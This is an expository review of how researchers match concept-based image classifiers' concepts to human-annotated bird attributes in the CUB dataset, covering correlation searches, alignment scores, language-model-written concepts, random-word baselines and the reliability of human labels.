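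## Matching concepts to annotated attributes by statistics, 2020 to 2023

Asking people to name concepts means recruiting new participants for every model, and BotCL's user study needed 30 people for each concept. Researchers can check concepts without new participants by using existing annotations. CUB gives, for each species, how often workers marked each of the 312 attributes as present, so a researcher can calculate whether a concept's values rise and fall with any of them. A named concept has only one attribute to compare, and in 2020 Koh and colleagues counted how often their model's concepts agreed with the labels. A learned concept has no attribute assigned to it, so the researcher has to search the whole list for the closest one and treat it as a possible name.

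### Searching the list for a match

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary network on CUB. The network named the right species in 77.5% of the test photographs. Just before it scores the species, it turns each photograph into 512 numbers, called its *embedding*. After training, they searched the embeddings for concepts, which they call components. Each component is a direction in the embedding, given by 512 weights for adding the numbers up into one score. They extracted 30 components and matched them to the attributes in five steps.

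1. Score every photograph on every component. If $e_n$ is the embedding of photograph $n$ and $h_k$ is the direction of component $k$, the score is $s_n^k = \langle e_n, h_k \rangle$.
2. Split each component into a positive and a negative half, because a strongly negative score for "white" may mean a black bird, and CUB has a separate attribute for that. Each half keeps the scores of its own sign, as positive numbers, and has 0 everywhere else. The 30 components become 60 halves.
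3. Average each half over all the photographs of a species, since the attribute percentages also describe whole species.
4. Compare these 200 averages with the 200 percentages for each attribute, using Spearman's rank correlation.
5. Take the attribute with the highest correlation as the match. The average of these best correlations is the score for the whole set of components.

Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the species, so it doesn't matter that component values and percentages are on different scales. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of species $i$, and there are $n$ species with no ties, then

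$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

Here is an invented example with five species and two of CUB's attributes.

| Species | Component average | Blue back | Blue nape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 92% | 85% |
| B | 0.70 | 80% | 90% |
| C | 0.50 | 35% | 60% |
| D | 0.30 | 45% | 20% |
| E | 0.10 | 3% | 5% |

The order for "blue back" matches the component's order except that C and D are swapped, so $\sum d_i^2 = 2$ and $r_s = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. For "blue nape", A and B are swapped instead, so the correlation is also 0.9.

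The calculation gives no reason to prefer either name. The component may respond to the back, to the nape, or to blue anywhere on the bird's upper side. Species with a blue back and a brown nape would help to decide. Photographs in which the nape is hidden would also help, but averaging over species discards the evidence from individual photographs. An exact tie is unlikely with 200 species, but an attribute that scores only 0.01 higher than the runner-up is hardly a better name. The name also depends on the list of attributes. The 112 attributes that most concept bottleneck models use include neither of these two, so the same component would probably be named "blue crown" or "blue forehead".

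### The results by method

Leemann and colleagues compared several ways of finding components, including two classical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds uncorrelated directions at right angles to each other, and independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions whose values are statistically independent. They showed that these methods are guaranteed to recover the true features of an image only if those features are uncorrelated or independent. The wing and head colours of birds are correlated, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

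Their own method, disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA), instead assumes that small changes in different features, such as a bird's wing and its head, affect different pixels. It searches for directions whose values depend on separate sets of pixels. A looser version, independent mechanism analysis (IMA), lets the sets overlap as long as the features' effects on the pixels are orthogonal. The last two methods in the comparison, ACE and ConceptSHAP, are earlier and lack such guarantees.

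The researchers knew exactly which features had produced each computer-generated picture of simple objects, and DMA recovered those features best in 11 of 12 settings. Nobody has a list of such features for real birds, so the researchers used CUB's attributes as a substitute. The table gives the average best correlation for the top component, the top ten and all 30.

| Method | Top 1 | Top 10 | All 30 |
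|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.789 | 0.602 | 0.440 |
| ICA | 0.515 | 0.442 | 0.390 |
| ACE | 0.623 | 0.579 | 0.527 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.655 | 0.596 | 0.545 |
| IMA | 0.657 | 0.601 | 0.535 |
| DMA | 0.701 | 0.626 | 0.559 |

PCA found the best single match but few other good ones. DMA had the highest average over all 30, but its lead over ConceptSHAP was only 0.014, and its score varied by about 0.011 between training runs. The results are good evidence that DMA matches the attributes better than PCA and ICA do, but weak evidence that it matches them better than ConceptSHAP does.

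ACE's concepts reached an average score of 0.527, even though Leemann and colleagues note that many of these concepts were about the background, for which CUB has no attributes. This is probably because backgrounds are correlated with species. A concept for open water has high averages for gulls and terns, and so does the attribute "white belly", so the two correlate even if the concept never responds to a belly.

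The first DMA component is a good match for "primary color: white". The two correlate strongly, and the photographs at one end of the component are of white birds while those at the other end are of black ones. When the researchers plotted one of their best matches by species, the species fell into two blocks, one with low attribute percentages and low component values, the other with high percentages and high values. Within each block the order was noisy. Spearman's correlation falls when species are out of order, so a correctly named component can still score well below 1. Some of the noise may come from the workers' labels. Leemann and colleagues call the analysis an initial attempt.

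### How high a correlation chance can produce

To judge an average of 0.559, we need to know what a meaningless component would score. Suppose a component's species averages are pure noise. Its correlation with any one attribute is then roughly normally distributed around 0, with standard deviation

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{199}} \approx 0.071.$$

A correlation above 0.2 is 2.8 standard deviations from 0, and the probability of getting one from a single attribute is about 0.0024. But the procedure tries 312 attributes and keeps the best. If the attributes are independent, the probability that at least one of them exceeds 0.2 is

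$$1 - (1 - 0.0024)^{312} \approx 0.53.$$

So more than half of all meaningless components would find a "match" of 0.2 or better, and about one in twenty would exceed 0.25.

The attributes are not independent, since birds with a blue back usually have a blue nape too. The search therefore amounts to fewer than 312 separate attempts, which lowers the chance level slightly. If the list were equivalent to 100 independent attributes, the typical best match by chance would be about 0.17.

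The species aren't independent either, and this matters more. CUB contains many close relatives, such as the various gulls, sparrows and warblers, which look alike and so have similar embeddings and attributes. If the 200 species were equivalent to only 50 independent ones, the standard deviation would double to 0.14 and the typical best match would rise to about 0.4.

A better baseline is to put random directions in the real embedding through the same five steps. Leemann and colleagues did this and were surprised that PCA and ICA, which scored 0.440 and 0.390 over all 30 components, were not much better than the random directions. The random directions must therefore have scored far above 0.2. An average of 0.559 is still higher, but any direction in a network that has learned to tell bird species apart would get much of that score.

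A high correlation therefore gives a candidate name, which still needs a separate test. One test is to choose the name using half of the species and calculate the correlation on the other half. If related species stay in the same half, the second correlation is not inflated by having picked the best of 312 attributes. This test cannot distinguish features that occur together in both halves, such as "blue back" and "blue nape", or "white belly" and open water. To tell those apart, someone has to check where in the photograph the component responds.

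### The concept alignment score

The search works for a concept that is a single number. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, needed a measure for concepts that are lists of numbers. In their model, each named concept has one list for when it is present and another for when it is absent, and the model mixes the two according to the concept's predicted probability. For CUB, each list has 16 numbers. The extra numbers help the model identify species, which it did correctly for 77.1% of photographs, compared with 73.0% for a standard concept bottleneck model. But the 16 numbers for "has white wings" could also encode much besides white wings.

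Their *concept alignment score* measures whether photographs with similar lists also have the same label. For each concept $i$, an algorithm called k-medoids sorts the test photographs into $q$ clusters, using only that concept's numbers. Let $C_i$ be the photographs' true labels for the concept and $\Pi_i$ the clusters they fall into. The *homogeneity* of the clusters is

$$h(C_i, \Pi_i) = 1 - \frac{H(C_i \mid \Pi_i)}{H(C_i)},$$

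where $H(C_i)$ is the entropy of the labels, a measure of how uncertain we are about a photograph's label, and $H(C_i \mid \Pi_i)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know its cluster. If every cluster contains only one kind of label, nothing remains uncertain and $h$ is 1.

Suppose five of ten photographs show white wings, and the algorithm splits the photographs into two clusters of five, one with four white-winged birds and the other with one. Knowing a photograph's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its label from 1 bit to 0.72, so $h$ is 0.28, although guessing each label from the cluster would be right 80% of the time.

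The full score averages $h$ over all $k$ concepts and over every number of clusters from 2 up to the number of photographs, $N$:

$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{N-2}\sum_{q=2}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(C_i, \Pi_i)\right).$$

To save time, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues increased $q$ in steps of 50.

Averaging over so many values of $q$ avoids an arbitrary choice but raises every score. When there are as many clusters as photographs, each photograph is alone in its cluster and $h$ is 1 whatever the model has learned. With half as many clusters, a concept whose numbers were pure noise would still score about 0.62 if the clusters were random pairs and one photograph in ten had the label. A score of 0.8 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and only the differences between models mean much.

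On CUB those differences were small, and one of them went the wrong way.

| Model | Alignment score (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network with no concept labels | 82.1 | 73.4 |
| Concept bottleneck, yes-or-no values | 81.2 | 67.1 |
| Concept bottleneck, values from 0 to 1 | 80.8 | 73.0 |
| Hybrid (named concepts plus free numbers) | 83.2 | 70.7 |
| Concept embedding model | 86.1 | 77.1 |

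The network trained without concept labels scored slightly higher than both standard concept bottleneck models. The margins of error overlap, so it may not be better, but a measure of alignment with human concepts should give it a clearly lower score.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that many CUB concepts occur only in particular species, so a network that groups photographs by species will also group them by concept. This is unavoidable because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so clusters that each contained a single species would get a perfect score for all 112 concepts. On a dataset of faces in which the researchers had balanced the concepts across the classes, the network without concept labels came last, as one would expect.

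The concept embedding model's lead of about five points over the standard models may partly have the same source. When the researchers searched for the photographs whose numbers for "has white wings" were closest to those of a given photograph, they found mostly birds of the same species. They take this as a sign that the model has learned a useful hierarchy, grouping birds first by wing colour and then by species. But it also means that these numbers reveal the species, which isn't part of the concept's name.

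They also trained the model on only 28 of the 112 concepts, then trained a simple linear model, or *probe*, to predict each of the other 84 from the numbers the model had learned. The probes were right 94.3% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the hybrid model. Most of those labels are "no", however, so a probe that always answered "no" would also be right most of the time. *Probing the Probes* (2025) argues more generally that probes often reach high accuracy by relying on spurious correlations, which makes their accuracy an unreliable measure of alignment.

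### Concepts cut out of the photographs

The concept embedding model needs a label for every concept in every training photograph. Jain (2023), in *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)*, used the approach of ACE to find concepts and label the photographs automatically. The program cuts the photographs of each species into segments at three levels of detail, groups segments that have similar representations in a network trained on other images, and merges similar groups across species. Each resulting group is a concept, and a photograph is labelled with that concept if one of its segments falls within the group. A concept embedding model then trains on these labels.

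On CUB, ACEM had an alignment score of 0.83. An ordinary network scored 0.81, a standard concept bottleneck model 0.83, and a concept embedding model with human labels 0.86. ACEM named the species correctly in 76% of photographs, one percentage point less than the ordinary network.

Jain attributes the loss of accuracy to the backgrounds. Cutting up a photograph of a wild bird produces many pieces of forest and sea, so some of the concepts have little to do with the bird. In one example, the concepts in the model's explanation of a black-footed albatross were its face and beak, its body and plumage, and water. A second experiment, with pairs of handwritten digits, fits Jain's account. The digits have no scenery, and ACEM classified them more accurately than the ordinary network did (94.7% against 92.8%).

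The backgrounds did not lower the alignment score below that of the ordinary network. But this is weak evidence that ACEM's concepts correspond to the attributes. The lead is only 0.02, and Jain calculated the scores on a subset of the concepts to save computing time. The formula requires the unnamed concepts to be paired with CUB's attributes, but Jain doesn't explain how this was done. And because the labels are class-level, a concept for water can score well by separating seabirds from songbirds.

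### Comparing directions

The matching can also take place inside the embedding, without species averages. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* used a subset of CUB in which each photograph had one of three colours and one of three sizes, and embedded the photographs with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. For each label, such as "white" or "small", it averaged the embeddings of all the photographs with that label and treated the average as the label's true direction. It then measured the cosine similarity between these true directions and the ones that various methods had found without labels, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

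Their own method, Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), looks for a family of concepts at once, such as the colours. It then removes the part of the embedding that they occupy and searches the rest for the next family. CCE scored 0.770, compared with 0.719 for ACE, 0.503 for PCA and 0.043 for random directions. Chance matches are not a problem here, unlike in the search through 312 attributes, because there are only six labels and two random directions in a large embedding are nearly always nearly unrelated.

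The true directions can also mix concepts. If most of the white birds were photographed near water, the average for "white" will partly reflect the water, and a method that finds the same mixture will score highly.

Concepts that closely matched their labels did not always work better together. The researchers used the values for two concepts, such as "small" and "white", to predict which photographs showed small white birds. The true directions had an average precision of 0.808. CCE's directions scored 0.648, slightly below PCA's 0.663, although PCA's were much further from the true ones. CCE did best on another test, which measured how well the concepts add up to the whole embedding.

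When the researchers ran CCE on all of CUB, it also found a concept that they named "Birds in Hands", whose highest-scoring photographs show somebody holding a bird. Anyone can recognise this concept, but none of CUB's 312 attributes describes it. A search like that of Leemann and colleagues would match it to whichever attribute is most common among birds that people hold. These birds are presumably small, so the result might be a weak match for "small". The name would be wrong, and the low correlation would wrongly suggest that people cannot recognise the concept. Somebody has to look at the photographs to tell such a concept from a meaningless one. The CCE researchers did this with the top ten for each concept, and noted that it takes considerable effort when there are many concepts.

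## Concepts written by language models, compared with human ones, from 2022

From 2022, researchers used phrases written by a language model as concepts. They asked the model, usually OpenAI's GPT-3, to describe each species. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, then scored how well each phrase fitted a photograph. These concepts are readable from the start, whereas a learned concept has to be named afterwards by searching a list of attributes or looking through photographs. Someone still has to check whether a photograph can show what the phrase describes, whether the phrase is true of the bird, and whether CLIP's score depends on the feature described.

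### How LaBo builds its concepts

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, built a concept bottleneck model called LaBo without any human concept labels. They gave GPT-3 five prompts about each species, covering its general look, appearance, colour, pattern and shape, and collected 500 sentences. A smaller language model, trained on 500 hand-annotated examples, cut the sentences into short phrases. For instance, it should extract "brown" and "white chest" from "The hen is brown and has a white chest". The program also removed species names so that the phrases would not identify the species.

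LaBo keeps 50 phrases per species, which makes 10,000 for CUB. The selection favours variety, and it favours phrases that CLIP associates with only a few species. If $p(y \mid c)$ is species $y$'s share of CLIP's total score for phrase $c$, the phrase's *discriminability* is

$$D(c) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid c)\,\log p(y \mid c).$$

The value is 0 if CLIP links the phrase to a single species, and about −5.3 if it links the phrase equally to all 200. The formula does not depend on whether the phrase is true or describes something visible.

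CLIP turns the photograph and the phrase each into a list of numbers, and the concept's value is the dot product of the two lists. A linear classifier then learns how much each of the 10,000 values should count towards each species. At the start of training, it gives extra weight to the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for that species. LaBo named the species correctly in 81.9% of CUB's test photographs, compared with 84.5% for a linear classifier that used CLIP's image numbers directly. With only one training photograph per species, LaBo scored 54.2% and the other classifier scored 47.7%.

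### Whether people could see what the phrases describe

Yang and colleagues tested LaBo's phrases on people. They picked 20 species at random, took the five highest-weighted phrases for each, and had three Mechanical Turk workers judge every phrase. The workers saw twelve photographs and selected those with a part or aspect that the phrase described.

For *factuality*, ten of the photographs showed the species the phrase belonged to. For *groundability*, the ten were the photographs that CLIP had scored highest for that phrase. Each measure is the share of those ten that the workers selected.

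On CUB, workers judged that a bird phrase fitted, on average, 28.0% of the photographs of its own species (factuality) and 15.6% of the photographs that CLIP ranked as its best examples (groundability). The averages over all eleven image collections in the study were slightly lower, at 24.0% and 14.1%. These figures seem inconsistent with Yang and colleagues' description of the concepts as largely factual and groundable.

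The scores may be somewhat too low, however. The other two photographs were controls from different classes, and the researchers discarded the answers of any worker who selected one, unless all the workers had done so. This works well for a phrase such as "feta cheese and kalamata olives", from the food images. But many birds have a white belly, and a worker who correctly selected a control photograph showing one would have been excluded.

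When the researchers chose phrases at random instead of using LaBo's selection method, factuality on CUB fell to 23.1%, but groundability rose to 23.1%. They suggest that the phrases LaBo selects are more specific and varied, which makes them harder for CLIP to match with the right photographs.

Some phrases describe things that no photograph can show. The phrase with the largest weight for the arctic tern was "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia". A birdwatcher can understand this and look it up, but cannot check it against the picture. CLIP's score for it may still help to identify the bird, perhaps because captions of tern photographs often mention northern places. Other phrases describe visible features but contradict each other. The top three for the horned lark include both a white horn on each side of its head and a black one.

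On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of common objects and animals, GPT-3's phrases scored higher on both measures than phrases taken from Wikipedia and the dictionary WordNet. But people don't write encyclopaedias and dictionaries to describe photographs, so this result doesn't show that GPT-3 describes a bird better than a person looking at it.

### What GPT-3 writes about birds

Most of GPT-3's phrases are fairly ordinary descriptions. In *Help Me Identify*, Sampat, Patel and colleagues (2024) asked it for three phrases about each CUB species and sorted all 600 by hand. Colours alone ("blue and white") and colours with a body part ("yellow breast") made up 60%. The rest mostly combined sizes, shapes and patterns with body parts. The phrases are close to CUB's list, and very different from the body parts that people named on heat maps in 2018.

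The phrases were also repetitive, with only 262 distinct ones among the 600. "Small" was used for 34 species and "white belly" for 29. For the American three-toed woodpecker, GPT-3 produced "three toes on each foot", presumably based on the name, though few photographs would show this clearly.

When a classifier relies on only three phrases, one false phrase can greatly reduce its accuracy. Sampat and colleagues turned each phrase into a question, such as whether the bird has a long pointed beak, and put it to a model that answers questions about images. The majority answer decided whether the species was present. For the vermilion flycatcher, one of GPT-3's phrases was a "white eye ring", which the researchers blame for an accuracy of 50.7%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy had been 97.3% with a single longer description. A model like LaBo is less affected by such errors because its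 classifier can give a bad phrase little weight. The classifier can also learn to use the phrase's score for something unrelated to its meaning.

### Why random words do almost as well

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the meaning of the phrases mattered by replacing them with nonsense phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. As before, CLIP scored the phrases on each photograph, and a linear classifier learned to identify the species from the scores.

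| Number of phrases | Random words: CUB accuracy (%) | GPT-3 phrases: CUB accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 13.0 |
| 512 | 64.8 | 67.6 |

With 512 phrases, GPT-3's descriptions were less than three percentage points better than nonsense. The number of phrases matters because this version of CLIP represents each photograph as 512 numbers, which can all be recovered from 512 different scores.

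Here is a small version of the argument. Suppose that CLIP used only two numbers for each photograph, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and that two nonsense phrases had the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their scores would be

$$s_1 = v_1 + v_2, \qquad s_2 = v_1 - v_2,$$

from which $v_1 = (s_1 + s_2)/2$ and $v_2 = (s_1 - s_2)/2$. If two species differ in $v_1$, a classifier can tell them apart by adding the two scores, although neither phrase has anything to do with birds.

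The same holds for 512 numbers. Let $v$ be CLIP's numbers for a photograph and $T$ the table of directions for 512 phrases, so that the scores are $s = Tv$. As long as no phrase's direction is a combination of the others, $T$ has an inverse, and any linear classifier $W$ that works on the photograph's numbers has an exact equivalent that works on the scores:

$$Wv = (WT^{-1})\,s.$$

Yan and colleagues point out that random phrases have directions nearly at right angles to each other, which preserves the information well. They also tried phrases that differed only in colour, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". These point in similar directions, and large sets of them did worse than random words.

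High accuracy with hundreds of concepts is evidence that the numbers CLIP computes from a photograph distinguish the species, but not that the model uses the meanings of the words. LaBo uses 10,000 phrases, far more than are needed to recover everything CLIP computes about a photograph, so its 81.9% accuracy is not evidence that the phrases are good descriptions.

The meaning of the phrases matters when there are only a few of them, because four scores cannot preserve the information in 512 numbers. With eight phrases, asking GPT-3 for "useless" visual features instead of useful ones lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 19.6%. This is some evidence that CLIP responds to the meaning of the phrases, but not that its score for a yellow head depends on the bird's head.

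### Thirty-two phrases, and a tidier vocabulary

Yan and colleagues looked for a much smaller set of concepts, because 10,000 are too many for a person to read through to understand a decision. Their program learns a fixed number of directions that separate the species well, while keeping them close to CLIP's directions for text. It then picks the GPT-3 phrase nearest to each direction. With 32 phrases for all 200 species, accuracy was 60.3%. The researchers describe this as close to what 10,000 phrases achieve, though LaBo had reached 71.8% with the same version of CLIP.

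The 32 phrases are easy to read but not always easy to apply. Six of them mention a white throat. One compares the bird's tail with those of "other pelican species", and another describes male mallards by name. Several mention actions, but only as the purpose of a body part, such as "Heavy bill for crushing seeds" and "Large feet for scratching in leaf litter". A photograph can show these body parts but seldom shows the bird using them in these ways.

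The search worked equally well on phrases that GPT-3 had written for the categories of ImageNet, most of which are not birds. The best 32 phrases gave 60.4%. ImageNet includes some birds, so the search may have picked phrases describing them, but the phrases evidently didn't have to describe the species they helped identify.

Yan and colleagues also built a more systematic vocabulary. They asked ChatGPT for the body parts people can use to tell birds apart, the colours a bird can have and the shapes of each part. Combining ten colours with 44 shapes gave 440 phrases, such as "red round wings" and "green webbed legs". This set is the most similar to CUB's attributes of all the generated sets, and each phrase is fairly easy to check against a photograph. But its best 32 phrases gave only 47.5% accuracy, almost 13 percentage points less than the best 32 of GPT-3's freely written phrases.

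This is probably because the free phrases contain more detail. "Gray head and yellow throat with white eye rings" covers three features, while the orderly list allows only one colour and one shape per phrase and has no stripes, spots or eye rings. Many of its combinations also fit few birds or none. However, a phrase with three features is a worse explanation, because when it gets a high score, the user cannot tell whether CLIP responded to the head, the throat or the eye rings.

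A classifier trained on all 312 of CUB's yes-or-no human attribute labels was right 47.4% of the time, compared with 48.6% for one using CLIP's scores for 16 of GPT-3's phrases. Yan and colleagues take this to mean that the human labels are noisier. That may well be true, but the results with random words suggest another reason. A CLIP score can carry information about the whole photograph, whatever the phrase means, whereas a human label records only whether one feature is present.

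### How often CLIP's scores agree with CUB's labels

Species accuracy cannot show whether CLIP's scores measure the concepts they are named after, so the scores have to be compared with human labels. Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, using CUB's 312 attributes as the concepts. Their model named the species correctly in 75.8% of photographs, but its concept accuracy was only 24.4%.

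That second figure presumably measures something like how many of the highest-scoring attributes the bird really has. It cannot be the share of all yes-or-no labels that CLIP got right, because answering "no" to everything would score far higher. It is therefore not comparable with the concept accuracy that Koh and colleagues reported.

For one orange and black bird, seven of CLIP's eight highest-scoring attributes were orange parts: the bill, upper tail, throat, breast, forehead, wing and upper body. CLIP had applied the bird's main colour to nearly every part. It did the same with a red bird, whose top attributes included a red eye and red wings. CLIP seems to have difficulty matching colours to parts, like the text model of Reed and colleagues that ignored word order.

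This hardly matters for a classifier. "Orange wing" helps it recognise orioles if CLIP gives the concept a high score for every oriole, even if the wings are black. But a person will read in the explanation that the wings are orange.

Selvaraj and colleagues improved the scores by adding a small trainable layer that corrects them. The layer is trained to predict the right species, to match the human labels where they exist, and to make concept scores similar for photographs of the same species and dissimilar for photographs of different species. This last aim spreads what the model learns from the labelled photographs to the unlabelled ones. With nine labelled photographs per species, concept accuracy rose from 24.4% to 63.5%, and species accuracy rose to 81.5%. For the orange bird, the highest-scoring attributes now included a black wing, a black nape and an orange breast.

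The method needs only 30% of the labels, but people must still give 561,600 answers, covering 312 attributes for each of nine photographs of 200 species. Part of the gain may come from the model recognising the species and then reproducing its usual attributes, because the training rewards similar scores for photographs of the same species.

California gulls and western gulls have almost identical labels for CUB's 312 attributes, and the improved model misclassified 27 of 30 California gulls. Selvaraj and colleagues added 128 of LaBo's phrases for these two gulls and two similar terns, which reduced the errors on California gulls to 14. The phrases, which GPT-3 wrote, may describe differences that CUB's list lacks. But the extra scores also gave the classifier more of CLIP's information about the photographs, so random words might have prevented some of the same errors.

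### Removing the species' names

LaBo removes species' names from its phrases, but other classifiers keep them. Menon and Vondrick's (2023) classifier, which is not trained on labelled birds, uses CLIP to compare a photograph with texts that contain both a species' name and GPT-3's description of that species. In *PEEB*, Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the text mattered.

| Text for each species | CUB accuracy (%) |
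|---|---|
| Name and its own description | 53.8 |
| Name and another species' description | 52.9 |
| Its own description only | 5.9 |
| Another species' description only | 0.6 |

Giving every species the wrong description barely changed accuracy as long as the name was included. Replacing the common names with scientific ones, such as *Passerina ciris* for the painted bunting, lowered accuracy to 7.7%. The classifier was evidently relying on names from CLIP's training captions, so the description shown beside the name was not the reason for its answer.

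With the descriptions alone, CLIP was still about ten times as accurate as with wrong ones, which did no better than guessing. CLIP therefore gets a little information from the words. LaBo also works without names and is far more accurate, largely because it learns from labelled photographs how to combine its scores.

Pham and colleagues' own classifier, PEEB, depends much more on its descriptions. GPT-4 describes twelve body parts of each species, a detector finds the parts in the photograph, and the model scores how well each part matches its description and adds up the scores. PEEB classified 64.3% of CUB images correctly with the proper descriptions and 0.9% with shuffled ones.

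By this test, PEEB depends heavily on the words. But when the researchers checked the descriptions of 20 bird species by hand, 45% did not accurately reflect the birds' features. A model can depend on a false description because it has learned from it. Pham and colleagues trained PEEB on photographs of about 11,000 species paired with GPT-4's text. If GPT-4 gave one species the wrong leg colour, PEEB would have learned to match that bird's legs with the wrong words. The description would then identify the species much as a name does.

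Two results suggest that the words in the descriptions do more than serve as arbitrary codes for species. Correcting some of CUB's descriptions raised accuracy on the species concerned by about ten percentage points. A version of PEEB trained without some of CUB's species still identified 41.7% of the photographs of those species from their descriptions, which it could not have memorised.

### Scoring a set of concepts before training

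Meaningless concepts were still a problem in 2026. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained models on ImageNet100, a collection with 100 categories, using either random strings such as "yeoxs" or terms from Roman law as the concepts. Accuracy was above 85% in both cases.

They trace this to models that compute both the concepts and the class with linear steps. If $f(x)$ is the network's list of numbers for an image, $W_c$ turns it into concept values and $W_f$ turns those into class scores, then

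$$W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x),$$

so with enough concepts, the two steps can do whatever a single linear classifier would do. Their framework, CBM-Suite, adds a non-linear layer before the concepts so that the steps no longer merge into one. This may not be a complete solution. The layer learns to reproduce the scores of a model such as CLIP, and if it did so perfectly, a large set of random strings would still preserve nearly all the information, as in Yan and colleagues' experiment.

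CBM-Suite also includes a way to judge a set of concepts before training a classifier on it. It standardises CLIP's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $c_{ik}$ is the standardised score of concept $k$ on image $i$, it then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and calculates their entropy:

$$p_{ik} = \frac{e^{c_{ik}}}{\sum_j e^{c_{ij}}}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_k p_{ik} \log p_{ik}.$$

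The score for the set of concepts is the average of $H_i$ over all images, and lower is better. A second version first averages the concept scores over each class. Tapli and colleagues assume that a good explanation uses few concepts, so a relevant set should produce strong responses to a few phrases and weak responses to the rest. With SAIL, a model similar to CLIP, they found that the scores of irrelevant concepts roughly followed a normal distribution, while those of relevant ones were more concentrated.

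In an invented example with four phrases, a bird with standardised scores of 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 has an entropy of 0.92. A bird with scores of 0.87, 0.87, −0.87 and −0.87 has an entropy of 1.12, which counts as worse. But the second bird may have two of the four features described, and an accurate description of a bird's parts and colours usually includes several features.

The entropy also depends on the size of the set. For $K$ irrelevant concepts with normally distributed scores, it is about $\ln K - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is 5.2 for 312 concepts and 5.9 for 624. A large relevant set could therefore score worse than a small irrelevant one, so only sets of the same size can be compared fairly.

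A low entropy also doesn't mean that the strong responses are correct, because the calculation uses no human labels. If CLIP gave high scores to "orange wing" and "orange upper tail" and low scores to everything else, the entropy would be low even for a bird with black wings and a black tail.

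## How far the human descriptions can be trusted

Any comparison with CUB's labels assumes that the workers described the birds correctly. Wah and colleagues warned in 2011 that attributes and part locations are more prone to error and personal judgement than species names. CUB has five workers' answers for each part location but only one worker's for each attribute, so it can't be used to check whether a second person would have described a bird the same way. Later researchers have looked into this by asking new people the same questions and by comparing each worker's answer with the majority answer for the species.

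### Graded answers

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) relabelled part of CUB's test set to make CUB-S. They recruited 89 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person described two photographs using all 28 groups of attributes, which gave 4,984 answers. For each group, participants ticked the attributes they thought possible and set a slider for each one between 0 and 100. Someone unsure about a bill's shape could give 70 to "dagger" and 30 to "cone". About half of the photographs were ones that several concept models had misclassified, so CUB-S is probably harder than CUB as a whole.

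Most photographs were described by only one participant. Where several people described the same photograph, their answers differed considerably, especially on the shape and pattern of the wings. Eye colour seemed easy to describe, and the values people gave for it nearly always added up to about 100. The totals for the colour of the upperparts varied more, partly because a bird can have two colours there and a high value can be right for both. Participants rarely chose "buff", even when it was appropriate, which is a problem because buff is one of the few colours left in the set of 112 attributes.

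Collins and colleagues also checked whether people were right as often as their values implied. The *expected calibration error* sorts the $N$ answers into bins by the probability that people gave, and compares this probability with how often the attribute was present:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{conf}_b$ is their average probability, and $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them for which the attribute was present. If people gave a probability of 90% to 100 attributes and 70 were present, the gap for that bin would be 0.20.

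Most participants had a low error, partly because many of their answers were correct zeros for rare colours such as purple. If 90% of someone's answers were correct zeros and the rest were off by 0.30, their error would be only 0.03. People tended to rate unlikely attributes too low and likely ones too high, often rounding to 0 or 100. They also often answered 50, where the bars started.

Collins and colleagues decided which attributes were present by averaging the original CUB answers over each species, which they acknowledge is only an approximation. A participant who noticed that the tail was hidden and spread the values over several shapes would seem poorly calibrated, because the species average favours one shape. Some of the measured error therefore comes from using these averages as the standard, although the researchers also found real mistakes when they checked answers by hand.

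### What graded answers did to the models

Collins and colleagues then used the CUB-S answers to correct concept embedding models, replacing a concept's predicted probability with the one a person had given. Some corrections changed a wrong species prediction to the right one, and others did the opposite. The researchers also tried an idealised procedure that knew the right species and always chose the most helpful remaining correction. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but the last few corrections, which often included upperparts colour, lowered it. Training on graded labels made this drop smaller but did not remove it. In the experiment by Koh and colleagues, every correction came from the dataset's own labels, so this problem could not arise.

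CUB's original certainty ratings are hard to use in this way. Someone has to decide what probability "probably" stands for, and that choice sometimes changed the models' accuracy dramatically. The ratings also don't show whether a worker who marked a bill as "probably" dagger-shaped was torn between two shapes or unsure about all of them.

Averages over a species worked much better as corrections than individual answers did. But the averages are the same for every photograph of a species, so they also help the model identify the species. Their advantage therefore doesn't show that they describe the photographs better.

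### Where two sets of labels disagree

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the workers' original labels for individual photographs with the class-level labels that Koh and colleagues derived from them by majority vote. Across the 112 attributes, the two sets agreed on about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers had marked "definitely" left about 55% of the pairs and raised agreement to about 84%.

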